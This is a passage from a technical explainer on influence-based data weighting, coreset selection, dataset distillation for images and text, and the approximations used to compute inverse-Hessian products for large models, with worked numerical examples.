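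In the same setting, unweighted subsets built by adding influential examples had lower test error than the full dataset at sizes between 33% and 90% of it. Borsos and colleagues also tried starting with the full dataset and repeatedly removing the examples with the most harmful influence. Accuracy rose at first, but once fewer than 90% of the examples remained, the subsets were significantly worse than random ones. The same derivative can evidently lead to very different subsets, depending on the initial data weights.

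### Experimental design and a convergence guarantee

For linear regression, the coreset problem is closely related to an older one. In experimental design, a scientist decides which measurements to take before seeing any results. A Bayesian V-optimal design is the set of measurements that minimises the expected error of the model's predictions, averaged over all the inputs of interest. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the parameters have a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda$, the quantity to minimise is

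$$G(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(X\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top D(w)X+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}X^\top\right)$$

where $X$ contains the inputs and $D(w)$ has the weights on its diagonal. The measured outcomes don't appear anywhere, which is why the scientist can choose a design in advance. Borsos and colleagues prove that, as the full dataset grows, the expected loss of a model trained on a given subset differs from this quantity only by the constant $\sigma^2/2$, the part of the error due to noise. The best unweighted coreset and the best design are then equally good, although the greedy algorithm may take different steps for the two objectives.

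The link is useful because $G$ is convex and smooth once the weights can vary continuously. For any outer loss $h(w)$ with these properties, the greedy algorithm has a guarantee. After it has chosen $t$ examples,

$$h(w_t)-h^* \;\le\; \frac{8L+4\epsilon_1}{t+3}$$

where $h^*$ is the lowest achievable loss, $\epsilon_1$ is the gap when the coreset has only one example, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $h$ can change. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and halving it takes roughly twice as many examples. Borsos and colleagues warn that $L$ could be large and might grow with the number of parameters.

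Convexity here means convexity in the data weights, and a training loss that is convex in the parameters isn't enough. In the three-number model, if the weight on the 5 increases from 1 while the other weights stay fixed, $\theta$ moves towards 5 and the target loss climbs from 0.5 towards 8 without reaching it. A convex function can't level off once it has begun to rise, so the guarantee doesn't cover even this model. For neural networks, Borsos and colleagues call their method a heuristic and rely on experiments.

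### Compressing CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Inverting the Hessian exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. For their experiments with a wide residual network of 2.7 million parameters, Borsos and colleagues approximated the inverse and gave every chosen image the same weight. They started with 2,500 random images, then repeatedly added a batch of the 250 images with the most favourable influence and retrained the network from scratch, until it was almost as accurate as with the full training set.

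This produced the coresets mentioned earlier, with about half of CIFAR-10 (23,500 images) and a third of SVHN (23,000 images). The goal was to match the accuracy of training on all the images, which was 95.30% for CIFAR-10 and 97.01% for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 coreset took 84 rounds. Each hypergradient took about two minutes, and each round also required retraining, so building the coreset took longer than training once on all the images. The finished coreset can be reused for many training runs, however.

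The experiment also tested a much simpler method, which keeps the images that a network most often "forgets", meaning it classifies them correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later. This method did as well as the influence-based one for coresets above 30% of CIFAR-10 and 14% of SVHN, which includes both headline results. The influence-based method did better at smaller sizes, where choosing forgotten images was worse than choosing at random.

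Both kinds of coreset were partly specific to the network used to build them. Borsos and colleagues trained a different network, VGG16, on 23,000 CIFAR-10 images chosen for the wide residual network. It reached 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.23% on the full dataset and 91.49% on a random subset of the same size. Alternating between the two networks while choosing images raised VGG16's accuracy to 93.88% but slightly lowered the wide residual network's.

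Results are stronger for simpler models. On four binary classification datasets with 9,000 to 600,000 examples, weighted coresets for logistic regression matched the full dataset's accuracy with less than 2% of the data. Unweighted coresets had to be about twice as large but were 150 times faster to build.

### GLISTER and the missing Hessian

Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *GLISTER*, wanted subset selection to make training faster, so they couldn't afford to retrain a model or invert a Hessian for each choice. Their outer loss is the loss on a validation set, and they estimate the effect of a subset $S$ by taking a single gradient step on it:

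$$\theta_S = \theta - \eta\sum_{j\in S}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta)$$

Adding another example $i$ to the subset moves the parameters by a further $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$. To first order, the target loss therefore changes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)^\top\,\nabla F(\theta_S)$$

The greedy rule adds the example whose gradient has the largest dot product with the target gradient. Borsos and colleagues observe that this is their selection rule with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, except that theirs also uses weights and a different outer loss.

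The unrolling equation from the previous section shows why GLISTER has no Hessian term. The equation tracks $r_t$, the effect of an example's weight on the parameters after $t$ training steps, starting from $r_0 = 0$. After one step, $r_1 = -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_0)$, which doesn't contain the Hessian. The Hessian enters from the second step onwards, because the change in the parameters alters the other examples' gradients, which then counteract part of that change. The influence formula gives the value $r_t$ reaches when these gradients balance the example's own, whereas GLISTER uses $r_1$.

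In the three-number model, replacing the Hessian of 3 with 1 triples every influence. With more parameters, replacing the Hessian with the identity can reverse the decision to raise or lower an example's weight. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 4 along one parameter and 1 along the other, the target gradient is (1, 1), and an example's gradient is (3, −1). The dot product is $3-1 = 2$, so the example appears helpful. With the inverse Hessian, the alignment is $3/4-1 = -0.25$, so raising the example's weight would increase the target loss once training has finished.

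Finding the best subset is NP-hard even for a single gradient step. But Killamsetty and colleagues show that for logistic, hinge and perceptron losses, the one-step problem has diminishing returns, meaning that an example helps less as the subset grows. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee covers only the model after one step, so the fully trained model may fall further short.

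In practice, GLISTER trains on the chosen subset for 20 epochs (passes through the subset), selects a new one, and continues. When selecting data for deep networks, it uses only the gradients of the last layer. On CIFAR-10, subsets of 10%, 30% and 50% made training about 6, 2.5 and 1.5 times faster, including selection time, and lost 3%, 1.2% and 0.2% in accuracy. These subset sizes aren't comparable with those of Borsos and colleagues, who kept one fixed subset, because a GLISTER run that trains on 10% of the images at a time may use many more of them in total.

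The validation set matters most when the training data are flawed. Some coreset methods choose examples whose combined gradient matches that of the full training set, so if that set is noisy, the subset will reproduce its noise. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) contrasts these methods with bilevel selection, which chooses a subset by whether training on it lowers a held-out loss, and considers the bilevel methods more robust to redundant data. When Killamsetty and colleagues gave wrong labels to 30% of a small DNA dataset and kept the validation labels clean, GLISTER beat both the other selection methods and training on all the data.

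The one-step rule can also train a separate network to assign the weights. Grangier, Ablin and Hannun (2023), in *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization*, use a small network with parameters $\alpha$ that reads an example and outputs its weight $w(z_i;\alpha)$. The hypergradient for this network follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\alpha h = \sum_i \frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}\,\nabla_\alpha w(z_i;\alpha)$$

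Each example's influence thus determines whether the network learns to give similar examples a higher or lower weight. The number of quantities to learn no longer grows with the dataset, and the network can assign weights to examples it wasn't trained on. Grangier and colleagues tested the approach on language modelling, translation and image classification. It improved on existing methods in some cases and failed in others.

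### What the ideal weights would be

Suppose that the training and target data come from distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, and that the target loss uses the same loss function as training. Ivanova and Ablin prove that one globally optimal choice of weights is the density ratio:

$$w^*(z) = \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The proof takes one line. With these weights, the training loss is

$$\int \ell(z;\theta)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,p(z)\,dz = \int \ell(z;\theta)\,q(z)\,dz$$

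which is the target loss itself. Training therefore minimises the target loss directly, and no other weights can do better. If dogs appear in 10% of the training photographs and 50% of the target photographs, and the dog pictures in the two sets are otherwise alike, each one should have a weight of 5. Statisticians already estimate this ratio for importance sampling, a technique for making data from one distribution stand in for data from another.

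The density ratio doesn't depend on the model, so in this ideal case the weights would describe only the data. A real optimiser may find different weights, because the density ratio is often one of many solutions. In the three-number model, the ratio puts all the weight on the 1, whereas the two gradient steps above put the largest weight on the 0 and still almost eliminated the target loss. A coreset is a special case in which the target data are the training data. The ratio is then 1 everywhere, and the problem is only interesting when the number of examples is limited.

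Real datasets are finite, and a target photograph will rarely be identical to any training photograph, so practical weights can only approximate the exact ratio. The proof also holds only if the training distribution covers everything in the target distribution. If the target contains penguins and the training set has none, $p$ is zero where $q$ is not, and no weighting of the existing photographs can reproduce the target.

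## Synthesising training examples by the same derivative

Reweighting a training set that contains no photographs of penguins cannot add one, but changing the pixels of its existing photographs could, at least in principle.

### From weights to pixels

Let $x_{ik}$ be one number in the content of example $i$, such as the brightness of one pixel. As in the derivation for a data weight, the gradient of the weighted training loss must stay at zero, so the pixel's effect on its own example's gradient and the effect of the shift in $\theta^*$ cancel:

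$$w_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ik}}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx_{ik}} = 0$$

Solving for the change in the parameters and applying the chain rule gives the hypergradient with respect to the pixel:

$$\frac{dF}{dx_{ik}} = -\,w_i\,\nabla F(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ik}}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$$

The last factor is a mixed derivative of the example's loss, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the pixel. The influence formula has the example's gradient in its place. The factors to the left are the same in both formulas except for $w_i$, so computing $H^{-1}\nabla F$ once is enough for all the weights and pixels.

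The two derivatives can rank examples very differently. In the three-number model, raising any training value by 1 raises the average by 1/3, so the derivative of the target loss with respect to each value is 1/3. Their influences, however, were −0.667, −0.333 and +1. For instance, giving the 0 more weight would lower the target loss, but replacing it with a larger number would raise the loss.

Koh and Liang reached the pixel formula by thinking of an edit as a replacement. They move a small amount of weight $\epsilon$ from an example $z$ to an altered version $z_\delta$, which changes the parameters at the rate

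$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(z_\delta;\theta^*)-\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)\big)$$

This is the influence of the new version on the parameters minus the influence of the old one. If the change is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately the mixed derivative times the change, which gives the formula above. (Their version has an extra factor of $1/n$ because they average the training loss.) When a 4 replaces the 5 in the three-number model, the formula correctly predicts that $\theta$ will fall by 1/3.

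Koh and Liang used the formula to make harmful training images. They took a dog-versus-fish classifier with 1,800 training images and chose a test image it classified correctly. They then changed the pixels of one training image slightly in the direction that raised the loss on the test image, retrained the last layer of the network, recomputed the derivative and repeated this up to 100 times. The altered image had to look identical to the original. Changing one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images they tried, and changing ten flipped all but one.

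Dataset distillation uses the same loop with the opposite sign. The synthetic examples also make up the whole training set and don't have to stay close to any original. In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) treat every pixel of every synthetic image as a hyperparameter and optimise the pixels with the formula above, using an approximate inverse Hessian. With one image per category, they had 7,840 hyperparameters for MNIST and 307,200 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 categories.

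In the simplest case, the synthetic set is a single number $s$. Training on it puts $\theta$ at $s$. The Hessian is 1, the mixed derivative is −1, and the slope of the target loss is $s-1$, so

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = -(s-1)\cdot 1\cdot(-1) = s-1$$

Starting from 5, gradient steps of size 0.5 take $s$ to 3, then 2, then 1.5, and on towards the target value of 1.

The formula needs an invertible Hessian, but a few synthetic images can't determine thousands of parameters. Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, distilled MNIST into ten images for logistic regression and added a small penalty on the parameters, which they found greatly helped convergence. The penalty also makes the Hessian invertible. With the same solver, implicit differentiation was four times faster than unrolling.

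### When the pixel derivatives reach zero

When no small edit can improve a set of synthetic examples, every pixel derivative is zero, but removing an example can still raise the target loss a lot. The synthetic set of −40 and 42 from earlier puts $\theta$ exactly on the target, where the target loss has no slope. The derivatives with respect to both values are therefore zero, and so are both influences. Yet removing the −40 would move $\theta$ to 42 and raise the target loss from 0 to 840.5.

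The pixel derivative can also be zero when the influence isn't. Take a model that multiplies its input by $\theta$, and train it on one synthetic example with an adjustable input $x$ and a label fixed at 1. With a penalty on $\theta$, the training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, and its minimum is at

$$\theta^* = \frac{x}{x^2+1}$$

Let the target loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, as before. A larger input $x$ gives the example more weight against the penalty, but the $\theta$ that fits the example is smaller. The target loss is lowest at $x=1$, where $\theta=0.5$ and the loss is 0.125. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero there, but the influence of the example is −0.125. Doubling the example's weight would raise $\theta$ to 0.667 and cut the target loss to 0.056, while removing the example would drop $\theta$ to 0 and quadruple the loss. So even when a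 synthetic set is perfectly optimised, how much each example matters has to be measured separately.

### Differentiating through a few training steps

The original method for dataset distillation doesn't train the inner model to a minimum. Wang and colleagues start from parameters $\theta_0$, take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the synthetic data, and measure the loss on the real data at the resulting parameters $\theta_1$. For a pixel $s_k$ of a single synthetic image $s$, the derivative is

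$$\frac{dF}{ds_k} = -\eta\,\nabla F(\theta_1)^\top\,\frac{\partial}{\partial s_k}\nabla\ell(s;\theta_0)$$

The mixed derivative and the target gradient remain, but the step size replaces the inverse Hessian, much as in GLISTER. Wang and colleagues also use several steps and differentiate through all of them. The unrolling equation then applies, with the mixed derivative in place of the example's gradient, and the Hessian reappears from the second step onwards. This version captures a pixel's whole effect over the steps it includes, but none of its effect after them.

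The result of a short training run also depends heavily on where it starts. In the small model with a step size of 0.5, one step on a synthetic value $s$ moves $\theta$ halfway to $s$. Training on $s = 0$ therefore moves $\theta$ from 2 to the target of 1, but from 6 it only reaches 3. A step size of 1 removes this problem because $\theta$ then moves to $s$ from any start. Wang and colleagues optimise the step size along with the images.

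With more parameters, a good step size isn't enough. For linear regression with $D$ independent features, Wang and colleagues show that one step can reach the optimum from every possible start only if there are at least $D$ synthetic examples. Images have thousands of pixels, so the synthetic set would need thousands of examples. In practice, they average the objective over many random initialisations, hoping that networks drawn from the same distribution respond to the images in similar ways. The task is much easier when the initial parameters are known. In that case, 100 synthetic images trained a CIFAR-10 network to 54% accuracy, against 80% for the full dataset.

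Unrolling many steps takes a lot of memory and compute, so later methods look for ways around it. One way is to replace the network with a model that has an exact solution. *Kernel Inducing Points*, the method in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020), uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts labels from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. If $K_{RS}$ contains the similarities between real and synthetic examples, $K_{SS}$ those among the synthetic examples, and $y_S$ the synthetic labels, the predictions for the real examples are

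$$K_{RS}\,(K_{SS}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,y_S$$

With kernel regression, the outer loss is an explicit function of the synthetic data, so ordinary differentiation gives the exact hypergradient, including the effect of curvature. The matrix to invert has only one row per synthetic example. The labels can be optimised too, and kernel regression reached 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 learned labels.

The exactness applies only to the kernel model. *DC-BENCH* (2022), a benchmark of distillation methods, describes the kernel as an approximation to a neural network. The kernel stays fixed during training, but a network's internal features usually change, so the derivative omits any effect a synthetic example has by changing those features.

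### Matching gradients

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, begin with a different goal, which is for training on the synthetic set to end at nearly the same parameters as training on the real set. The final parameters may be far from the starting point and hard to reach, so they require the two training runs to stay close at every step. Two runs that are at the same parameters will take the same next step if their gradients are equal. This reduces the problem to

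$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t} D\big(g_S(\theta_t),\,g_R(\theta_t)\big)\right]$$

where $g_S$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the average loss on the synthetic and real data, and $D$ measures the distance between them. The algorithm draws random initial parameters, adjusts the synthetic images to bring the gradients closer, trains the network briefly on those images, and repeats. It treats the current parameters as fixed while adjusting the images, so it never differentiates through earlier training steps.

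How this relates to influence is easiest to see when $D$ is half the squared distance. The derivative of one term with respect to a pixel is then

$$(g_S-g_R)^\top\,\frac{\partial g_S}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

If the network has finished training on the synthetic data, $g_S$ is zero, and if the target loss is the average loss on the real data, $g_R$ is $\nabla F$. The expression then becomes $-\nabla F^\top\,\partial g_S/\partial x_{ik}$, which is the hypergradient with the inverse Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. Gradient matching thus keeps the mixed derivative and the target gradient but ignores how the other synthetic examples would limit the resulting change in the parameters.

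If the synthetic and real data have exactly the same gradient at one parameter setting, one plain gradient step from there has the same effect on every possible target loss with either dataset. The gradients may differ at the next step. In the three-number model, the average slope at $\theta=0$ is −2. A single synthetic value of 4 with a data weight of 0.5 has the same slope, so a step of size 0.5 takes $\theta$ to 1 in both cases. There the slopes are −1 for the real data and −1.5 for the synthetic value. Training ends at $\theta=2$ on the real data and $\theta=4$ on the synthetic value.

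Matching gradients at many parameter settings constrains the synthetic data much more. The Hessian is the rate at which the gradient changes, so two datasets with equal gradients throughout a region also have equal Hessians there. In the example, only a synthetic value of 2 with a weight of 1 matches the slope at two different values of $\theta$, and it reproduces the whole training run. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) notes that training trajectories are identical when the gradients match. With real networks the match is only approximate, and small errors can add up over many steps.

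Zhao and colleagues also ignore the length of the gradient. For each output unit of each layer, they compare the two gradients using one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They found that comparing each unit separately works better than flattening all the gradients into one long vector. In the three-number model at $\theta=0$, however, every positive synthetic value would count as a perfect match.

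The method outperformed simple ways of choosing real images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from new random initialisations reached 28.3%, 44.9% and 53.9% accuracy with one, ten and fifty synthetic images per category, compared with 14.4%, 26.0% and 43.4% with the same numbers of random real images. Training on the full dataset reached 84.8%, about 31 percentage points more than fifty synthetic images per category. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where one synthetic image per category gave 91.7% and fifty gave 98.8%, less than a percentage point below the full dataset.

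Like influence scores, gradients give more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. *CAFE* (2022) argues that this harms distillation late in training, when a few hard or noisy images produce most of the gradient and bias the synthetic set towards them. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) treats the same uneven weighting as an advantage. It interprets gradient matching as a comparison of local image features that gives more weight to those the loss is sensitive to, and conjectures that this partly explains why gradient matching outperforms plain feature matching. Both could be right, depending on whether the hard examples are informative or mislabelled.

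### Matching longer stretches of training

Small errors accumulate less if the objective compares the two runs over many steps. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, first train networks on the real data and store their parameters along the way. They call these the expert trajectories. They then start a network from one of the stored points, $\theta^E_t$, train it on the synthetic data for $N$ steps, and compare the result with the expert's parameters $M$ steps further on:

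$$\frac{\big\|\theta^S_{t+N}-\theta^E_{t+M}\big\|^2}{\big\|\theta^E_t-\theta^E_{t+M}\big\|^2}$$

The denominator is the squared distance that the expert travelled, so stretches with large and small movements count on the same scale.

$N$ and $M$ can differ, and *Enhancing Generalization via Sharpness-Aware Trajectory Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2025) attributes this to the dense information in synthetic data, which allows faster training. In the small model with a step size of 0.5, two expert steps take $\theta$ from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. One step on a synthetic value of 3 also takes $\theta$ from 0 to 1.5, but training on that value until convergence would take $\theta$ to 3 instead of 2. From a starting point of 1, the best synthetic value would be 2.5, so no single value fits every stretch at this step size. With a synthetic step size of 0.75, the value 2 fits them all.

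Because this method differentiates through $N$ steps, it captures some of the curvature that matching a single gradient leaves out. But it drops the target loss, and the gap between the two parameter vectors replaces $\nabla F$ in the derivative. The method therefore penalises an error in a parameter that hardly affects the predictions as much as an equal error in one that affects them strongly.

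*Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) reports that as the number of synthetic images per category grows, matching later parts of the expert trajectory starts to help and matching early parts tends to hurt. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes other refinements. Some encourage the expert to follow a flatter path, some replace its jagged path with a straight line, and one adjusts the length of the matched stretch during distillation.

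### Matching features without training

Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, remove the inner training altogether. They pass real and synthetic images of the same category through a network with random parameters and compare the average features, which are the numbers the network computes from each image. If $\psi_\vartheta$ is such a network, the objective is

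$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\vartheta}\left\|\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\psi_\vartheta(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\psi_\vartheta(s)\right\|^2$$

where $R$ and $S$ are the real and synthetic images of one category. The derivative with respect to a pixel depends on how the features change with that pixel. It contains no target gradient, no Hessian and no training loss.

Matching features is linked to influence only through the last layer of a classifier. Zhao and Bilen show that, within a category, the average gradient for each output of that layer is a weighted average of the features, with larger weights for images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about. Matching features gives every image the same weight, so it resembles gradient matching for a network that makes equally large errors on all of them. In the three-number model, if the feature is the value itself, the best single synthetic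 value is 2, which reproduces ordinary training exactly. But it is still 2 when the held-out target is 1, because the calculation doesn't use the target.

Zhao and Bilen report that an earlier gradient-matching method took 15 hours on a GPU to produce 500 images for CIFAR-10, as long as training six networks on the full dataset. Their own method was 45 times faster, with comparable or better results, and could also produce 1,250 images per category.

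They found that random networks worked about as well as trained ones for computing the features. But *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023) argues that random networks cover only a small part of the possibilities, and that the link to gradient matching implies features should match throughout training, not just at the start. The influence formula supports this criticism in one respect, because an example's influence depends on the current model, and a random network can't show which examples a trained one still gets wrong.

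### Why text is harder

All of these methods change pixels by tiny amounts. Text consists of discrete tokens, so it can't be adjusted this way. Koh and Liang's replacement formula applies to swapping one word for another, but they didn't test it on text, and it scores one proposed swap at a time instead of giving a direction in which to move.

Early work on text got around this by optimising embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* that the resulting examples work only for models with the same embeddings, so those made for BERT are useless for fine-tuning RoBERTa, a closely related model. Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* that replacing each optimised embedding with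 that of the nearest real token produces incoherent text that carries little of the training signal.

GradMM, published in 2025, deals with the second problem by repeatedly mapping the embeddings to real tokens during optimisation. Between mappings, it adjusts the embeddings for a few steps to improve the gradient match, with a penalty that draws the embeddings and the real tokens together. To keep the text readable, it considers only tokens that are likely at each position according to a language model. The output is ordinary text, so other models can train on it too. Ogawa and colleagues report that it transfers well between model families.

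GradMM matches gradients only at the pretrained parameters, and only for the model's last layer, to save compute. It therefore preserves the effect of one plain gradient step on that layer. These restrictions may matter less for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because fine-tuning starts from known parameters and usually moves them only a little.

Pakdamansavoji and colleagues extended GradMM to unlabelled text. In the original version, the model learns to produce one particular word for each category, such as one for positive film reviews. Examples in a category therefore have gradients that point in similar directions, so a few synthetic examples can reproduce the combined gradient. The extended method sorts the texts into groups and finds the next tokens to which the model gives a much higher probability in one group than in the data as a whole. The 100 most distinctive tokens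 for each group replace the category word.

They tested it by compressing 50 real texts into 5 synthetic ones and fine-tuning phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on them. Accuracy averaged over five classification datasets was 10.2 percentage points higher than with the best method for choosing 5 real texts. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy was 89.5% with the synthetic texts and 72.1% with the real ones, but on a dataset of emotions in tweets the synthetic texts had no real advantage. One of the synthetic examples for negative film reviews describes a teacher giving a boring lecture.

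The method can also handle a stream of new data. It compresses each new batch into 5 examples, then distils those and the previous 5 into a new 5. Average accuracy over the stream was 6.6 points higher than with the best memory of real examples, and a version with labels led by 8.5 points.

Selecting a subset of real texts first can make distillation faster and its results better. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled texts. Picking 50 at random and distilling those into 5 gave 86.0% accuracy and took 30% less time than distilling all 1,000 directly, which gave 82.7%. Replacing the random choice with a more elaborate selection rule lowered accuracy to 82.1%. Distillation still took about seven minutes, compared with five seconds for selection alone.

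Other methods avoid optimising tokens. DiLM trains a language model with a gradient-matching loss to write the examples, then generates up to a hundred times as many as it needs and selects among them. UniDetox, which aims to make language models less toxic, needs no gradients. It generates text to which an ordinary model assigns a much higher probability than a copy fine-tuned on toxic text does. Its developers interpret this as an implicit form of gradient matching, in which training on the text moves the parameters away from toxicity. Text generated with GPT-2 also reduced toxicity in larger models from other families, including LLaMA-2.

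Ogawa and colleagues found that nearly all the published work concerned text classification and that none of it used a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters for distillation. The 2026 experiments with phi-1.5 also concern text classification and use a model no larger than that. A good synthetic set for teaching a model to solve mathematical problems might look very different, because the correct output is a long chain of reasoning instead of a single word, and a few examples may be unable to reproduce the combined gradient of so many different answers.

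## Computing the derivative for large models

Influence scores and hypergradients both require $H^{-1}\nabla F$. A large model's Hessian has too many entries to store, but standard software can multiply it by any vector without storing it. Each product takes a small multiple of the time needed to compute one gradient. Several methods use these products to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla F$.

Researchers in influence estimation and bilevel optimization have arrived at much the same approximations, often under different names. In the table, $p$ is the number of parameters, $K$ the number of iterations, $c$ the number of Hessian columns used and $T$ the number of training steps. REPLAY, in the last row, divides training into $b$ segments. The table omits constant factors.

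| Approximation | Name in influence estimation | Name in bilevel optimisation | Memory | Time | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix as the inverse Hessian | Gradient dot product, TracIn | One unrolled step | $p$ | One target gradient | Ignores curvature |
| First $K$ terms of a Neumann series | LiSSA | Neumann approximation, or $K$ unrolled steps at a minimum | $p$ | $K$ Hessian–vector products | Too small where curvature is low; diverges if the step size is too large |
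| Conjugate gradients | Same name | Same name | $p$ | $K$ Hessian–vector products | Unstable when the Hessian is noisy or its curvatures differ widely |
| Low-rank Hessian | Arnoldi iteration, gradient projection | Nyström method | $cp$ | $c$ Hessian–vector products and a $c\times c$ inverse | Wrong curvature in the directions left out |
| Small factors for each layer | K-FAC, EK-FAC | K-FAC | $p$ | $p^{1.5}$, once per model, plus passes over the data | A bias that more computation doesn't remove |
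| Differentiation through the whole run | Unrolled differentiation, MAGIC | Metagradient, REPLAY | $b\log_b T$ saved states | $1+\log_b T$ training runs, plus the backward steps | Exact for one run, but can overflow |

For every row except the last, scoring a whole training set also requires a pass over all the data to take a dot product with each example's gradient. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that this pass can be a substantial part of the total computation.

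### Leaving out the curvature

GLISTER replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which reduces an influence score to a dot product of gradients. TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

The identity approximation can be good enough for an optimiser, which recomputes the derivative after every step and so can correct a poor direction later. Lorraine and colleagues trained a network to alter CIFAR-10 images in ways that would help a classifier learn, with 6,659 hyperparameters in all. Test accuracy was 92.6% without hyperparameter optimisation, 94.1% with the identity approximation and 94.7% when they unrolled three steps. Dropping the curvature kept about 70% of the gain from unrolling.

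A score used only once gets no such correction. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) removed random sets of training examples from short stretches of language-model training and retrained. Dot products from a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with the results, while differentiating through the same stretches gave linear datamodeling scores of 0.57 to 0.99.

### Neumann series and unrolled steps

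For any number $a$ between 0 and 2, the inverse is the sum of a series:

$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \cdots$$

Suppose a one-parameter model has a Hessian of 0.5, so the exact inverse is 2. The first three partial sums are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The identity approximation stops at the first of these. For a matrix, the Neumann series has the same form, with a step size $\eta$ to keep it from diverging:

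$$H^{-1} = \eta\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^j$$

Multiplying the series by a vector takes one Hessian–vector product for each term after the first. Koh and Liang used a version called LiSSA, which estimates each product from a random batch of training data.

Lorraine and colleagues proved that this is unrolling in another form. At a minimum, further gradient steps leave the parameters where they are, so the Hessian $H$ and example $i$'s gradient $g_i$ stay the same at every step. The unrolling equation from earlier, $r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta(Hr_t+g_i)$, then gives the following after $K$ steps from $r_0=0$:

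$$r_K = -\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^j\,g_i$$

So unrolling $K$ steps at a minimum of the loss gives the same result as $K$ terms of the series. With a Hessian of 0.5, a gradient of 1 and a step size of 1, $r$ is −1 after one step, −1.5 after two and −1.75 after three, and it approaches −2. The Neumann method needs less memory because it reuses the final parameters for all $K$ terms, whereas ordinary unrolling stores the last $K$ states of training. Away from a minimum, the Hessian changes from step to step and the two methods give different answers.

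The partial sums converge only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the largest curvature. The three-number model has a Hessian of 3, so the true inverse is 0.333. With a step size of 1, the partial sums are 1, −1 and 3, which move further from the true inverse. With a step size of 0.25, they are 0.25, 0.313 and 0.328, which move closer to it.

Curvature varies widely across directions in a large model, and a step size small enough for the directions of highest curvature makes convergence slow in those of lowest curvature. With a step size of 1 and ten terms, the estimated inverse is 1.998 in a direction with curvature 0.5, where the true inverse is 2, but only 9.6 in a direction with curvature 0.01, where the true inverse is 100. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after $K$ terms has roughly the effect of adding $1/(\eta K)$ to the damping. In their experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST,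 influence scores predicted the results of retraining much less well when the low-curvature directions were left out.

*HYPERINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) uses an iteration that doubles the number of terms at each step by replacing the current estimate $X$ with $X(2I-HX)$. For a Hessian of 0.5 and a starting value of 1, it gives 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, approaching the true inverse, 2. Because the iteration multiplies whole matrices, the paper applies it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters, and replaces each Hessian block with a smaller matrix. This replacement assumes that the columns of each gradient matrix are independent, have the same distribution and average to zero.

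They also found that LiSSA often diverged when they used it to invert random matrices. The version they describe has no step size, which is equivalent to a step size of 1, so the divergence may be at least partly due to the same problem that the three-number model has with that step size.

### Conjugate gradients and Nyström

The vector $H^{-1}\nabla F$ also minimizes the bowl-shaped function $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top Hx - x^\top\nabla F$. Conjugate gradients searches for this minimum along a sequence of directions chosen so that each step preserves the progress of earlier ones. This is efficient with an exact Hessian, but the directions no longer preserve earlier progress when each Hessian–vector product comes from a different random batch.

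Lorraine and colleagues compared conjugate gradients with the Neumann method on a small house-price problem, where they could compute the exact hypergradient. The conjugate gradient estimate was closer to the exact value, but after enough outer steps the Neumann estimate often had the more accurate direction, which is mostly what an optimiser needs. In the image-alteration experiment, conjugate gradients was unstable and did worse than using the identity matrix.

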